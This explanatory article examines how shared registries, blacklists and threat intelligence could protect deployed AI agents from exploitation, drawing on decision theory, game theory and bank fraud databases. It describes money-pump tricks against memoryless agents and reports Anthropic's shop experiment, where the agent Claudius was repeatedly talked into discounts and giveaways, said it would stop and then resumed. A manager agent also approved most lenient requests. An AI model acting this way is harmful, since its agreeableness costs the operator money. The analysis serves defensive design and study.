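# Shared reputation, blacklists and threat intelligence among deployed AI agents

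## Why would an AI agent need other agents' experience?

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that buys, sells, negotiates or uses software tools on someone's behalf, often without a person approving each step. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and bears its losses. The developer is the company that trains the underlying model, and many operators' agents may run on the same model. A counterparty is any person, firm or other agent that the agent deals with. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, describes payment systems through which agents can already agree terms, hold funds and pay one another. It also cites an unaudited figure of over $3 million in payments between agents on a single platform, made with no escrow and no check that the seller delivered.

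Most counterparties want an ordinary trade, but exploiters profit from flaws in an agent's choices rather than from a fair exchange. If the agent starts each task with no record of earlier ones, an exploiter can use the same trick on it again. One proposed remedy is a shared registry, where several operators write and read reports about counterparties or tactics. Banks and lenders have long pooled fraud and credit records in a similar way.

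### The money pump

The simplest example of an exploitable flaw comes from decision theory. Suppose an agent choosing between two hotel rooms takes the better-rated one if their prices differ by $25 or less, and the cheaper one otherwise. Room A costs $220 and is rated 9.0, room B costs $200 and is rated 8.5, and room C costs $180 and is rated 8.0. The agent prefers A to B and B to C, because each price gap is only $20, but it prefers C to A, because that gap is $40. Each of these choices looks sensible by itself.

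Now a reseller offers to swap bookings for a fee of $1 (too little to change any of the comparisons). The agent holds A. It swaps A for C, getting the $40 price difference back and paying the $1 fee. It then swaps C for B and B for A, each time paying a $20 price difference and another $1. The price differences cancel out, so the agent is back in room A and its operator is $3 poorer. Nothing about the agent has changed, so the reseller can repeat the trades, and a hundred rounds cost the operator $300. This is a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss.

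Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells the same story about a professor who pays a dean three bribes of $20 and ends up with the contract he started with. Philosophers use the story to argue that cyclic preferences are irrational, but Gustafsson thinks the simple version is weak for that purpose. It catches someone who judges each trade as if it were the last, which he calls myopic choice, and it can also catch someone who picks a plan without asking whether they will later depart from it. It fails against someone who foresees all three offers and predicts their own later choices. They would realize that if they accepted the second offer, they would also pay at the third to get the original contract back, so they would stop after the first trade. Gustafsson goes on to build other pumps that catch people with foresight too. He also points out that losing to an exploiter who knows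 more than you do need not be a sign of irrationality.

The reseller remembers what worked last week, but a deployed agent may not. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that anyone who knew a pump was running would refuse the next trade. One reply defends the memoryless case as a toy problem that illustrates the key issues, but for AI agents, starting without memory is a common default.

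### Why people stop paying

This can happen to people too. In an interview transcript from the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student says he would rather play bet B, a near-certain 400 points, than bet A, a slightly less than one-in-three chance of 1,600. Yet he prices A at 550 points and B at 400. Lichtenstein sells him A for 550, lets him trade it for B, and buys B back for 401, leaving him down 149 points. Before the first round is over he remarks, "I'm losing money", and then he asks how many times they are going to do this. He never finds a set of answers he is happy with.

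Psychologists call this pattern, choosing one bet while putting a higher price on the other, a preference reversal. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews experiments that penalize people for it. In a 1990 experiment by Chu and Chu, participants who gave inconsistent answers had to go through losing cycles of trades, known as money pumps. They quickly learned to give answers that nobody could exploit, and they applied the lesson to new bets. Cherry and Shogren found in 2007 that participants also learned this when they only heard about money pumps through hypothetical examples and lost nothing. This suggests that, for people at least, a warning can teach some of what a loss would.

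Loomes and colleagues, however, doubt that consistent preferences are what protects people outside the laboratory. They note that open money pumping occurs mainly in confidence tricks, which people probably escape by following crude rules, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door. Firms have even cruder protections: a ledger that shows the money leaving, a clerk who remembers the supplier's name, a manager who can change the rule, and a bank to complain to. All of these depend on something lasting from one transaction to the next.

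### Memoryless episodes and identical copies

Some commercial agents keep nothing between sessions by default. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the developer documentation for agents that run on the company's Claude models, each session starts with a fresh context, and the agent loses its accumulated state when the session ends. A task that begins this way is a memoryless episode. If the reseller spreads the three hotel swaps over three such episodes, the agent has to judge each swap as though it were the only one, however capable the model is.

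Operators can change the default by attaching a memory store, a collection of text files that the agent reads and updates. Anthropic lists "prior mistakes" among the things worth storing. Several sessions can use the same store, but each store belongs to one workspace, a division of a single customer's account, so other operators can't learn from it. With private memory alone, an exploiter can still profit once from every operator it can reach, even if each agent recognises the money pump as a mistake afterwards.

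The problem is worse when many agents run on one model, because they share its training and therefore its flaws. A con artist has to size up each human victim afresh, but an exploiter who finds a trick that works on one of a thousand such agents can try it on all of them. In the hotel example, one lap on each of a thousand agents brings in $3,000 without cheating any operator twice. The trick will sometimes fail, because operators give their agents different instructions and a model's answers vary from run to run, but that hardly matters when another attempt costs the exploiter almost nothing.

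*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) infers attitudes to risk from models' choices, and its estimates vary by nearly a factor of four between model families. A trick tuned to one family may well fail on another. Within a family, it should keep working until the developer corrects the flaw in every copy.

### A shop that went back to giving discounts

The best-documented case of an agent losing money to its counterparties comes from a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model, Sonnet 3.7, run the shop, which consisted of a refrigerator and some baskets of goods. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. The customers were Anthropic staff, who immediately began trying to make it misbehave.

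According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* report, customers talked Claudius into handing out discount codes, and others then used those codes to argue down prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced a plan to eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

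Claudius did have a tool for keeping notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit into the text the model can process at one time. This makes the case slightly different from the hotel example, and perhaps more worrying, because it shows that an agent can reach the right conclusion, have somewhere to write it down, and still act as before when the next customer asks politely. Anthropic called learning and memory "substantial challenges" in this phase, and suspected that training the model to be helpful had made it too ready to agree.

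Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes the second phase of the experiment, in which the company moved Claudius, the agent running the shop, to the newer models Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5. Anthropic also gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, showed it the purchase cost of each item, and appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as its manager. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, while refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money in spite of Cash, and that Cash had blind spots because it was the same underlying model as Claudius. A second agent adds little as a check when it is a copy of the first. Fixed procedures, which Anthropic likened to institutional memory, helped more. For example, Claudius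 had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

The staff grew tired of pressing for discounts and tried other tricks. One tried to buy gold bars below their market value. Another got both agents ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which a 1958 US law forbids. Anthropic then handed the shop over to reporters in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom. They talked the agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and its entire inventory, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

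These customers were having fun with an experiment, and Anthropic had deliberately added no special defences against them. The losses are therefore weak evidence of how often a real shop would meet such customers, but they show that eagerness to please remained a weakness through several changes of model and tools.

### How inconsistent are the models' preferences?

Claudius gave in to persuasion, which is slightly different from having circular preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested six models directly for inconsistency, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model received a short description of what a person wanted and judged flights, apartments and hotel rooms on that person's behalf. For some questions, the model had to state the most the person would pay for one item. For others, it saw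 two offers and had to say how much the second price would have to change for the person to like both equally.

If the answers come from a single utility function, meaning one fixed dollar value U for each item, then answers to the two kinds of question must agree. An offer of item x at price p is worth U(x) − p. For a second offer of item y at price q, the price change should equal [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p]. If two flights have the same price and a model values the first at $400 and the second at $350, it should answer that the second must become $50 cheaper.

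The researchers asked each model 300 questions, 15 times each with no memory between calls, and averaged the answers to remove most of the random variation. Then they searched for the item values that best reproduced all the averages. For every model, the best fit still left more error than chance could explain. The typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. For Claude Opus 4.8, it was about $17 on a flight and $109 on a hotel room. Depending on the model, answers to the two kinds of question favoured opposite offers in 2.1% to 12.5% of comparisons, which is the same flaw the student had.

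Ford and colleagues show that one utility function can account for the answers about pairs of offers exactly when those answers add up to zero around every closed loop. This condition is closely linked to money pumps. If the answers around a loop add up to something else, an exploiter could in principle trade with the agent around it in the right direction and charge that sum on every lap. Nobody in the study ran such a pump, though, and the models were estimating someone else's wishes, not spending money. The study also has no human comparison group, so it does not show whether people would have done better.

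Language models sometimes have circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) reports that seven open-weight models, choosing between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and potential accident victims, were more circular than any single ranking with random noise could produce. The paper suggests that a model behaves as if it held several rankings, each internally consistent, and drew one at random for each answer. If so, a counterparty can repeat a question until the agent answers from a ranking that suits the counterparty, and an agent that keeps no memory between episodes will not know that anyone has asked before.

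Some evidence points the other way. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* finds that models are coherent about economic content, much like textbook rational agents, and that their failures come from sensitivity to features that should make no economic difference. This is less reassuring for an operator than for an economist, because the counterparty usually writes the offer and so controls some of those features.

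### What could be shared, and by whom

If an operator discovers the hotel reseller's scheme, it could warn others in three ways. It could add the reseller to a blacklist, a registry of parties to be refused (usually called a blocklist for email and network addresses). An agent can use a blacklist without understanding what the reseller did. The operator could also add its complaint to a reputation score, a number that summarises reports about a party's past conduct. If 31 of the reseller's 240 deals have led to complaints, the score might be 87%, and an agent could still book through it but refuse to pay any swap fees. Or the operator could describe the trick, which is a chain of swaps, each with a small fee, that ends at the original booking. Security specialists call this threat intelligence, meaning shared descriptions of attacks, attackers and the traces they leave. A description still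 helps when the reseller changes its name or somebody else copies the trick, but anyone who reads it can also learn the trick.

Agents could share their experience themselves. In *XferAgent*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) observe that most agent memory is local, so an agent can't use the lessons other agents have already learned. In their system, each agent turns a finished task into a short note labelled "success" or "failure". A failure note describes the strategy that failed or the check that was missing. Before the note enters the common pool, the system removes the original task, the final answer and the full record of what the agent did. Other agents retrieve notes that resemble their current task, with some preference for notes that have accompanied good results elsewhere. Li and colleagues report better performance than with earlier memory methods on research questions, simulated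 household chores and programming exercises. None of these tests involves a counterparty who tries to cheat or a contributor who lies.

Operators are more obvious parties to a registry than agents, because they see the bank account and have a loss to report, while the agent may have seen only a series of agreeable trades. But operators compete with one another and may not want to reveal whom they deal with. A developer may be able to see the same trick turning up across many customers at once, which neither the agent nor its operator can see. It can also publish what it learns, as Anthropic did with the shop, but then would-be exploiters can read the report as well as operators.

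## When do shared reports make exploitation unprofitable?

Whether an exploiter keeps going depends on how much it can earn before others stop dealing with it. Suppose the hotel reseller raises its fees, so that each lap of swaps earns it g after the cost of failed attempts. After each success, the victim reports the reseller to a shared registry with probability d. One report ends all the reseller's dealings, because every agent checks the registry and refuses to trade with a listed party.

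Let E be the number of successes the reseller can expect. It always gets the first one, since nobody can report a trick before it has worked. With probability 1 − d no report follows, and the reseller can expect E more. So E = 1 + (1 − d)E, which gives E = 1/d, and the reseller can expect to take g/d in all. If g is $5 and d is 2%, it can expect 50 successes and $250. The number would vary widely by chance, with half of such resellers on the list within 35 successes and about 13% getting past 100.

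The registry never reduces the takings to zero, so exploitation becomes unprofitable only when the exploiter has more to lose than g/d, the gain from each cheat divided by the chance that it leads to that loss. Suppose a reseller with an honest business on the side gains $5 from each cheat but runs a 2% risk of losing that business. Cheating is unprofitable if the business is worth more than $250, as almost any real booking firm would be. If the reseller could lose only an account that cost $20 to set up, victims would have to report at least one in four successful cheats to make cheating unprofitable. A lower reporting rate would be enough only if new accounts cost more.

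The exploiter also chooses g, and people are least likely to report small losses. If taking $50 a time raised the chance of a report to 40%, the reseller could expect only $125, so it would do better to stick to thefts of $5.

### Private memory, delay and gaps in membership

If each operator keeps its own notes and shares nothing, each has to catch the reseller for itself, so the reseller can expect $250 from each, or $250,000 from 1,000 operators. This assumes that every operator deals with the reseller often enough to catch it. If each meets it only ten times, with a 2% chance of catching it each time, the reseller takes about $46 per operator, compared with $50 if nobody kept notes. Sharing helps most against parties that each operator seldom meets, because private notes are a poor defence against them.

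Delay can undo much of this benefit. A reseller running software might complete 100 laps a day, so if a listing takes three days to reach other agents, the reseller gets 300 more successes and its takings rise from $250 to $1,750. Even if victims reported every success, it would still take $1,505. Listing a fast exploiter sooner can reduce its takings more than catching a larger share of its cheating.

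When only some operators join the registry, the losses fall mainly on those who don't. If 400 of the 1,000 operators stay outside and rely on their own notes, the reseller takes $250 from all the members combined and $250 from each outsider, or $100,250 in total. The members are well protected, but exploitation is still profitable.

There is no limit on what a reseller can earn if some agents ignore listings. If one agent in ten trades without checking, a listed reseller that approaches 100 agents a day still makes $50 a day, or another $250 in five days.

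### Can strangers manage without a registry?

Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, studied how people who keep changing partners can hold one another to honest dealing. His first result assumes that they know only what has happened to them personally. Wolitzky's survey, *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), explains the mechanism. A fixed population pairs off at random each period to play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both are honest than if both cheat. Everyone begins honest, but anyone who meets a cheat starts cheating too. Cheating therefore spreads until it hurts the person who began it. If people care enough about the future, the fear of this keeps them all honest.

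The mechanism works only if victims remember being cheated. An agent that begins each task afresh does not, so retaliation spreads no further than the first victim. The mechanism also requires everyone to be willing to stay honest as long as others do. Wolitzky describes a result he proved with Takuo Sugaya that cooperation among anonymous players collapses in a large enough population if each player has even a small fixed chance of being someone who always cheats. A market that contains dedicated exploiters meets this condition. Even where the threat works, it does so by making honest traders cheat one another, which no operator would want from its agents.

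Kandori's second result is much more encouraging for registries. It shows that a community can achieve any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence, and the community updates these labels systematically.

The label can be simple. According to Wolitzky, a record of a party's own past actions is an unreliable basis for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because it doesn't distinguish cheating an honest partner from punishing a dishonest one. This matters much less when parties can punish by refusing to trade. Nobody gains by refusing to trade with an honest partner, so the record need not show whether a refusal was justified. Theory therefore gives firmer support to a blacklist that leads only to refusals than to one that leads to retaliation.

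Who writes the record also matters. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies players who choose which signals about their past to disclose. When they expect to stay in the game for a moderate length of time, they can sustain some cooperation if they lose less by being honest with a cheat than with an honest partner, but none if they lose more. A registry of exploiters would do better to collect its reports from the people they dealt with.

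### The law merchant

The best-known model of such a registry is based on medieval trade. Private judges settled disputes between merchants under a body of commercial rules called the law merchant, often without any power to seize a foreign merchant's goods. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked why merchants obeyed these judges.

In their model, no two traders meet twice, and nobody sees how other people's trades turn out. An honest trade earns each side 1, while cheating an honest partner earns a larger amount, α. With no records, everyone cheats. The model then adds a judge. Before a trade, each party can pay a fee Q to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment. After the trade, a victim who asked beforehand can appeal at a cost C, and the judge, who always discovers the truth, awards damages J. Nobody can force the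 cheat to pay, but the judge records the unpaid judgment, and later partners who ask about it will refuse to trade honestly with the cheat.

Honest trade is stable for a given J when two inequalities hold:

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

Here δ is the weight a trader gives to next period's profit compared with this period's, and f(J) is what it costs the cheat to pay damages of J, including anything lost in the transfer. The right-hand inequality requires damages to at least cancel the gain from cheating and cover the victim's cost of complaining. The left-hand one requires that paying cost no more than all the future profit from honest trade, or the cheat would rather leave for good. This is the same comparison as between the $5 gain and the honest booking business, except that here the victim always complains, so d is 100%.

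Shared reports can sustain honest trade even when cheating pays well and reporting is expensive. In one of the paper's examples, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest profit, and a complaint costs three times that profit. Half of whatever the cheat pays is lost in the transfer. Honest trade still survives if traders value next period's profit at 90% or more of this period's. The high cost of complaining does little harm in practice, because nobody has to complain when the threat of a complaint deters cheating.

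The design discourages free-riding, which means enjoying a benefit that others pay for. A trader who checks records helps to deter cheating against everyone, but could skip the fee and rely on others to check. The judge therefore hears appeals only from traders who checked first, so anyone who skips the check becomes an easy target. Damages give victims a reason to report cheating. An ordinary blacklist offers them nothing, so a victim may decide that "what's lost is lost", as Milgrom and colleagues put it, and not report it.

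Software makes checking easier than it was for merchants. A query can cost a fraction of a cent, and an operator can set up its payment system to block any transfer that no query preceded. But three other assumptions fit agents badly:

- The medieval victim knows he has been cheated and the judge can confirm it. The hotel reseller keeps every promise it makes, so a judge who examined any one of its swaps would find a willing buyer who got the room it asked for.
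- The judge rules before the cheat trades again. Software can complete hundreds of trades while a complaint is waiting.
- The cheat has honest profits to protect, under a name that he can't easily change. Some exploiters have neither.

The judge may be dishonest too. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who demands a bribe from an honest trader and threatens to falsely report an unpaid judgment if the trader refuses. Under certain conditions the threat fails, because a trader who pays once expects the judge to demand more, and a judge only loses fees by making demands that traders refuse. They think it is harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a genuine judgment. A company running a commercial registry could face the same temptation, since exploiters would pay well to have their entries deleted.

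The history is also in dispute. Milgrom and colleagues took much of their inspiration from the Champagne fairs, international markets of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) finds that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. If so, the model's mathematics still holds, but the fairs are no evidence that a private registry could deter cheating alone. Milgrom and colleagues also concede that their model doesn't explain how news of a cheat reached other markets. A merchant could cheat at a small fair and return to Champagne with his rights intact. Similarly, an exploiter reported to one registry could keep its good standing in another if the two don't exchange records.

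### Would competing operators join?

The law merchant already has his records, but a new registry would have to persuade competing firms to hand theirs over. *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) studies this problem among banks. In its model, each bank knows which borrowers in its own area are creditworthy but knows nothing about people who have just moved in. The newcomers' old banks have that information, so if the banks pool what they know, each can lend to newcomers as safely as to its existing customers.

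The drawback for a bank is that its rivals learn which of its customers are worth poaching. According to Jappelli and Pagano's later survey (2000), banks have more reason to share when borrowers move often, demand for loans is large and handling the data is cheap, and less reason when new competitors can easily enter the market. If a bank's only advantage is what it knows about local customers, it will never share, even where sharing would benefit society.

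Some of this carries over to agents, and it mostly favours sharing. Bank customers move house only occasionally, but an online counterparty can approach every operator on the same day, so nearly every counterparty is new to the operator it approaches. A list of bad counterparties also gives away less than a list of good customers, because nobody wants to poach an exploiter. But a bank can see when a borrower misses a payment, whereas an operator may never notice that a reseller has extracted $5 from its agent. An operator may also have less reason to share if it is happy to see its rivals lose money.

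There is some evidence that firms reluctant to share information later change their minds. *How Voluntary Information Sharing Systems Form*, by the economists Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, examines a credit bureau for American business lenders. The paper suggests that lenders weighed access to new markets against more competition for their existing borrowers. Those that stayed out at first lost borrowers to members, and eventually joined. Reluctant agents could also end up joining, but for a different reason. Exploiters that members turn away will look for outsiders, so staying outside should expose agents to more exploitation as the registry grows.

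### Who would file the reports?

Members of a registry don't necessarily report to it. The probability d depends on both how often victims notice a loss and how often they then report it. If victims notice one successful exploit in ten and report a fifth of those, d is 2%. If they reported every one they noticed, d would be 10%, and the reseller's expected takings would fall from $250 to $50.

An operator may lose money by reporting. Suppose that writing up a complaint takes $10 of staff time. The reseller has the same prospects after every unreported success, so a report saves the members an expected $250 in total. That is well worth $10 to the group, but it comes to only 25 cents for each of 1,000 operators. The victim may not gain even that, since it already knows from its own notes to avoid the reseller. Automatic reporting would cut the staff time, but the operator would still be helping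 its rivals.

Reporting can also provoke revenge. Wolitzky cites a study of eBay in 2006 and 2007, when buyers and sellers rated each other. Sellers tended to rate buyers soon after the buyers rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving bad ratings for buyers, probably to prevent retaliation.

Credit bureaus usually respond to free-riding by giving access only to members who contribute. Each lender would like to use the others' data without giving up its own, so bureaus threaten fines or expulsion (Jappelli and Pagano, 2005, *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing*). PayNet, the bureau for American business lenders, requires a lender to share all its past, present and future credit files, let PayNet collect them directly from its computers, and submit to audits (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2016, *Information Sharing and Lender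 Specialization*). Joining takes six months on average.

This works because every loan creates a file, so PayNet can check whether a lender has withheld any. Exploits leave no such record, so an operator that reports nothing may be hiding its losses or may not have noticed any. The registry could collect every transaction and look for exploits itself, but few operators would agree to that. The rule also shuts out small operators that have nothing to contribute yet, which makes them the easiest targets.

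Another remedy is to pay for reports. Jappelli and Pagano suggest in their survey that lenders who take more information than they supply should compensate those who supply more than they take. In the reseller's case, a reward of $15 would cover the victim's $10 of staff time and cost each of the 1,000 members only 1.5 cents. But the reward would also give people a reason to invent complaints. An exploiter could have an accomplice report a name it no longer needed and collect the reward.

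Governments can make reporting compulsory. In many countries, the central bank runs a public credit register, and every bank it supervises must report to it. Jappelli and Pagano warn that this can discourage banks from investigating borrowers themselves, because their rivals get the results for free. These registers also usually exempt loans below a certain size, and a similar exemption for agents would probably leave a steady series of $5 losses unreported. Even with compulsory reporting, losses that nobody has noticed will go unreported.

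The length of the punishment also affects reporting. Wolitzky describes work by Ali and Miller in which temporary exclusion can get people to tell the truth about who has cheated, but permanent exclusion can't. Listings that expire would let the reseller come back and take another $250 each time, but they may still be worthwhile if they keep agents reporting.

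## What have banks and lenders gained by pooling fraud and credit records?

Banks and lenders have run shared registries for decades, so they have had to decide who must report, how much proof a report needs and when a listing expires. Economists have also had time to measure whether sharing helps.

### How a fraud database works

Cifas, a not-for-profit membership organisation, runs the UK's largest database of fraud risks. Suppose a member bank refuses someone a loan because they applied with forged payslips. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* require the bank to file a case when four conditions hold. The bank must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud, its evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous, and the conduct must fit one of a set of defined case types. The bank must also have refused or ended a product because of the fraud, unless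 it was obliged to provide the product or the fraudster had already had the full benefit of it.

According to Cifas' *Information for consumers*, an entry can include a name, address, date of birth, employment and document details, and the internet address of the device used. When the same person later applies to another member for car finance, that member searches the database for entries that match the application. A matching device or address could reveal the applicant even under a different name.

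A member that finds a match with another member's record must weigh it in proportion to the product and its own appetite for risk, rather than let the match decide the application. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Legitimate Interests Assessment* describes refusals as following an investigation. Entries can stay in the database for up to six years, and the people named in them can challenge them. Only members can search the database, and they must file their own cases in return.

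Two of these rules would be useful to agents. A member normally has to turn a customer away before it can file a report, so it loses some business if it makes a careless or malicious accusation. Members also report attempted fraud, so a fraudster can be listed without having stolen anything.

An agent that refuses a suspicious offer can protect others by reporting it, even though its own operator has lost nothing. The earlier calculation for the hotel reseller assumed that nobody could report a trick before it had worked. Suppose instead that a fraction a of the reseller's targets see through the trick and report it, while each success still leads to a report with probability d. The expected number of successes, E, then satisfies E = (1 − a)[1 + (1 − d)E], so E = (1 − a)/(a + d − ad). With d at 2% and a at 10%, the reseller can expect fewer than eight successes and about $38. If the same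 one in ten targets refused without reporting the trick, the reseller could still expect 50 successes and $250.

Cifas runs a separate intelligence service where members can report suspicions that fall short of its standard of proof. They must use the main database whenever they have enough evidence to meet that standard. Keeping the two apart lets members warn one another early without treating a suspicion as a finding of fraud.

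### American account screening, MATCH and COSMIC

In the United States, ChexSystems and Early Warning Services screen people who want to open bank accounts. Member banks report accounts they closed over unpaid overdrafts or suspected fraud, and other banks check applicants against those reports. The legal standard for reporting is lower than Cifas's. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a bank must not report information that it knows, or has reasonable cause to believe, is inaccurate. A bank that refuses an applicant because of a report must tell the applicant which service supplied it. ChexSystems generally keeps entries for five years and Early Warning Services for seven.

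Mastercard's MATCH system lists merchants instead of customers, and is the closest of these systems to a blacklist of counterparties. A merchant that takes cards needs an acquirer, the bank or payment firm that handles its card payments. According to The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, every acquirer must check MATCH before it accepts a merchant, and must add any merchant it drops for one of 13 listed reasons. These include excessive chargebacks, which are payments that the card network reverses after a customer disputes them. The magazine considers some of the reasons clear-cut and others subjective.

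A listing lasts five years and also names the merchant's principal and guarantor, so an owner can't escape it just by forming a new company. A later acquirer may still accept the merchant, but few want to. According to The Green Sheet, merchants are removed practically only if an acquirer added them by mistake, or if they were listed for failing to meet card-security standards and have since fixed the failure.

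Singapore has taken a more cautious approach with COSMIC, a platform where banks voluntarily share information about possible money laundering, sanctions evasion and misuse of companies or trade finance. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched it with six large banks in April 2024 (MAS, 2024). Before then, confidentiality rules had prevented banks from warning one another about customers. The minister Alvin Tan explained the design in a speech to parliament, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore Amends Financial Services & Markets Bill 2022* (2023).

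A bank can share information about a customer only after noticing several "red flags", such as unexplained payments that don't fit the customer's business. It can then ask another bank for information, volunteer information to another bank, or put the customer on a watchlist that all members see, with each step requiring stronger signs than the one before. Under the original 2021 proposal, a bank that received volunteered information would have to reassess its own customer within a reasonable time, according to *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information*, a summary by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

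The members keep the exact red flags secret so that criminals can't work around them. Before sharing information, a bank should consider whether the customer has a valid explanation, and banks must correct errors afterwards. A bank should not close an account solely because of information from COSMIC. In return, the law protects banks from civil suits over reports made in good faith and with reasonable care. Tan's speech included no fixed expiry date for entries.

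Under both COSMIC and Cifas, a person is supposed to investigate a match. That makes sense for a loan or a company account, but nobody will spend half an hour investigating a $20 hotel swap. Agents making small purchases would probably refuse to deal with anyone who matched, so a registry built for them might need a higher standard of proof than COSMIC, even though the sums are much smaller.

### Does sharing change how people behave?

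The cleanest evidence comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment*, Brown and Zehnder (2006) set up a credit market in which nobody could force borrowers to repay. When there was no credit registry and lenders and borrowers could not deal with each other repeatedly, the market collapsed because lenders correctly expected borrowers to default. Adding a registry significantly raised both repayment and lending.

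In a second version, lenders and borrowers could choose to keep dealing with each other. Here the registry made little difference to efficiency, because borrowers repaid in order to keep their lender. But it led to fewer long relationships and left lenders less able to profit from borrowers who couldn't borrow elsewhere.

Agents without memory are much closer to the first market, even when they deal with the same reseller every week, so Brown and Zehnder's result suggests they would gain a lot from a shared registry. An operator with a few regular suppliers and good records of its own has less to gain.

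Outside the laboratory, credit reporting may help lenders because borrowers behave better or because lenders choose them better. Liao, Martin and Wang, in *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, separated these effects by warning some borrowers that the lender would report how they repaid. The warnings cut default rates by 3.7 to 7 percentage points. They worked about as well on people who had already taken out a loan as on people who hadn't, so the drop in defaults can't have come mainly from bad borrowers staying away. The warnings also raised loan take-up by 4.1 percentage points, apparently because borrowers expected a good record to help them elsewhere.

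This is direct evidence that people cheat less when they know others will hear about it, though it applies best to counterparties with an honest business to protect, like the booking firm.

Checking records helps lenders too. Burlando, Kuhn and Prina (2023), in *The Role of Credit Reports in Digital Lending*, studied a Mexican lender that dealt with strangers online and already had its own way of scoring them when it began using credit bureau scores to screen applicants. They compared loans made just before and just after the change and found that borrowers became 10–13% more likely to repay. This method can't rule out that something else that changed at the same time caused the improvement.

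In *Sharing Information in the Credit Market*, Doblas-Madrid and Minetti (2013) used contracts from a US bureau for business lenders. The lenders joined at different times, so the economists could compare what happened as each one gained access to the shared files. Late payments and defaults fell, especially among firms that lenders otherwise knew little about. Lenders did not become less likely to ask for guarantees, so the better information doesn't seem to have made them careless.

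Sharing records can also change whom a lender deals with. When branches of the microlender Génesis joined a credit bureau, the share of individual borrowers arriving and leaving rose by about 14 percentage points, and repayment improved, according to J-PAL, a research network that evaluates anti-poverty programmes. Borrowing groups that received training about the bureau took 27% more loans from other lenders, having learned that they could use their good records. Honest resellers could have a similar reason to want a registry for agents if it recorded honest dealing as well as complaints.

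Lenders sometimes stop sharing data, however. *Unraveling Information Sharing in Consumer Credit Markets* (2025) examines data on how much American credit card customers pay each month. Between 2013 and 2022, the share of card accounts for which lenders passed this information to credit bureaus fell by 53 percentage points, and none of the six largest card lenders now provides it. A rival can use payment data to identify customers who carry a balance and are therefore profitable. Cifas, by contrast, calls fraud "a non-competitive issue". A registry for agents will probably last longer if it leaves out how much each operator spends with its good suppliers.

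### What can several banks see that one can't?

The systems described so far all depend on a member noticing something suspicious. Money launderers often avoid detection by moving funds through several banks. If money passes from a shell company at one bank to a second company at another and returns through a third, each bank sees only an ordinary payment. The circular flow is visible only when someone combines the banks' records.

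The Bank for International Settlements, an organisation owned by central banks, tested pooled records in Project Aurora, which reported in 2023. The project used simulated payments, including laundering, to compare analysis across banks and countries with conventional monitoring inside single banks. The joint approach found up to three times as much laundering with up to 80% fewer false alarms, though these are best-case results on artificial data. Some of the gain came from better methods that a single bank could have adopted alone, because the conventional monitoring applied fixed rules while the joint analysis looked for suspicious networks and behaviour.

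Project Hertha, which the same organisation ran with the Bank of England and reported in 2025, addressed a narrower question. It gave banks in a simulation extra warnings from an analysis of the payment system that connected them. The banks found 12% more illicit accounts than they would have without the warnings, and the improvement was 26% for kinds of crime they hadn't seen before. These smaller figures are probably a better guide to what pooling adds when members already have decent monitoring of their own.

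The reseller's swaps form a loop, like the transfers used to launder money. When the reseller spreads them over three episodes and the agent keeps no memory between episodes, the agent sees only part of the loop, like a bank that sees only one of the transfers. The operator could find the loop in its own ledger, but only the combined records of many operators would show that the reseller takes a $1 fee from hundreds of agents whose bookings end where they began.

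In May 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) announced a trial that pools data from five banks to train models that detect scams (MAS, *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Collaborates With Banking Industry To Harness Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). MAS will begin a study early in 2027 to plan an industry-wide version, according to Zaidi's *Singapore working towards industry-wide AI system to detect scams across banks* (2026).

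### What the consortia report about themselves

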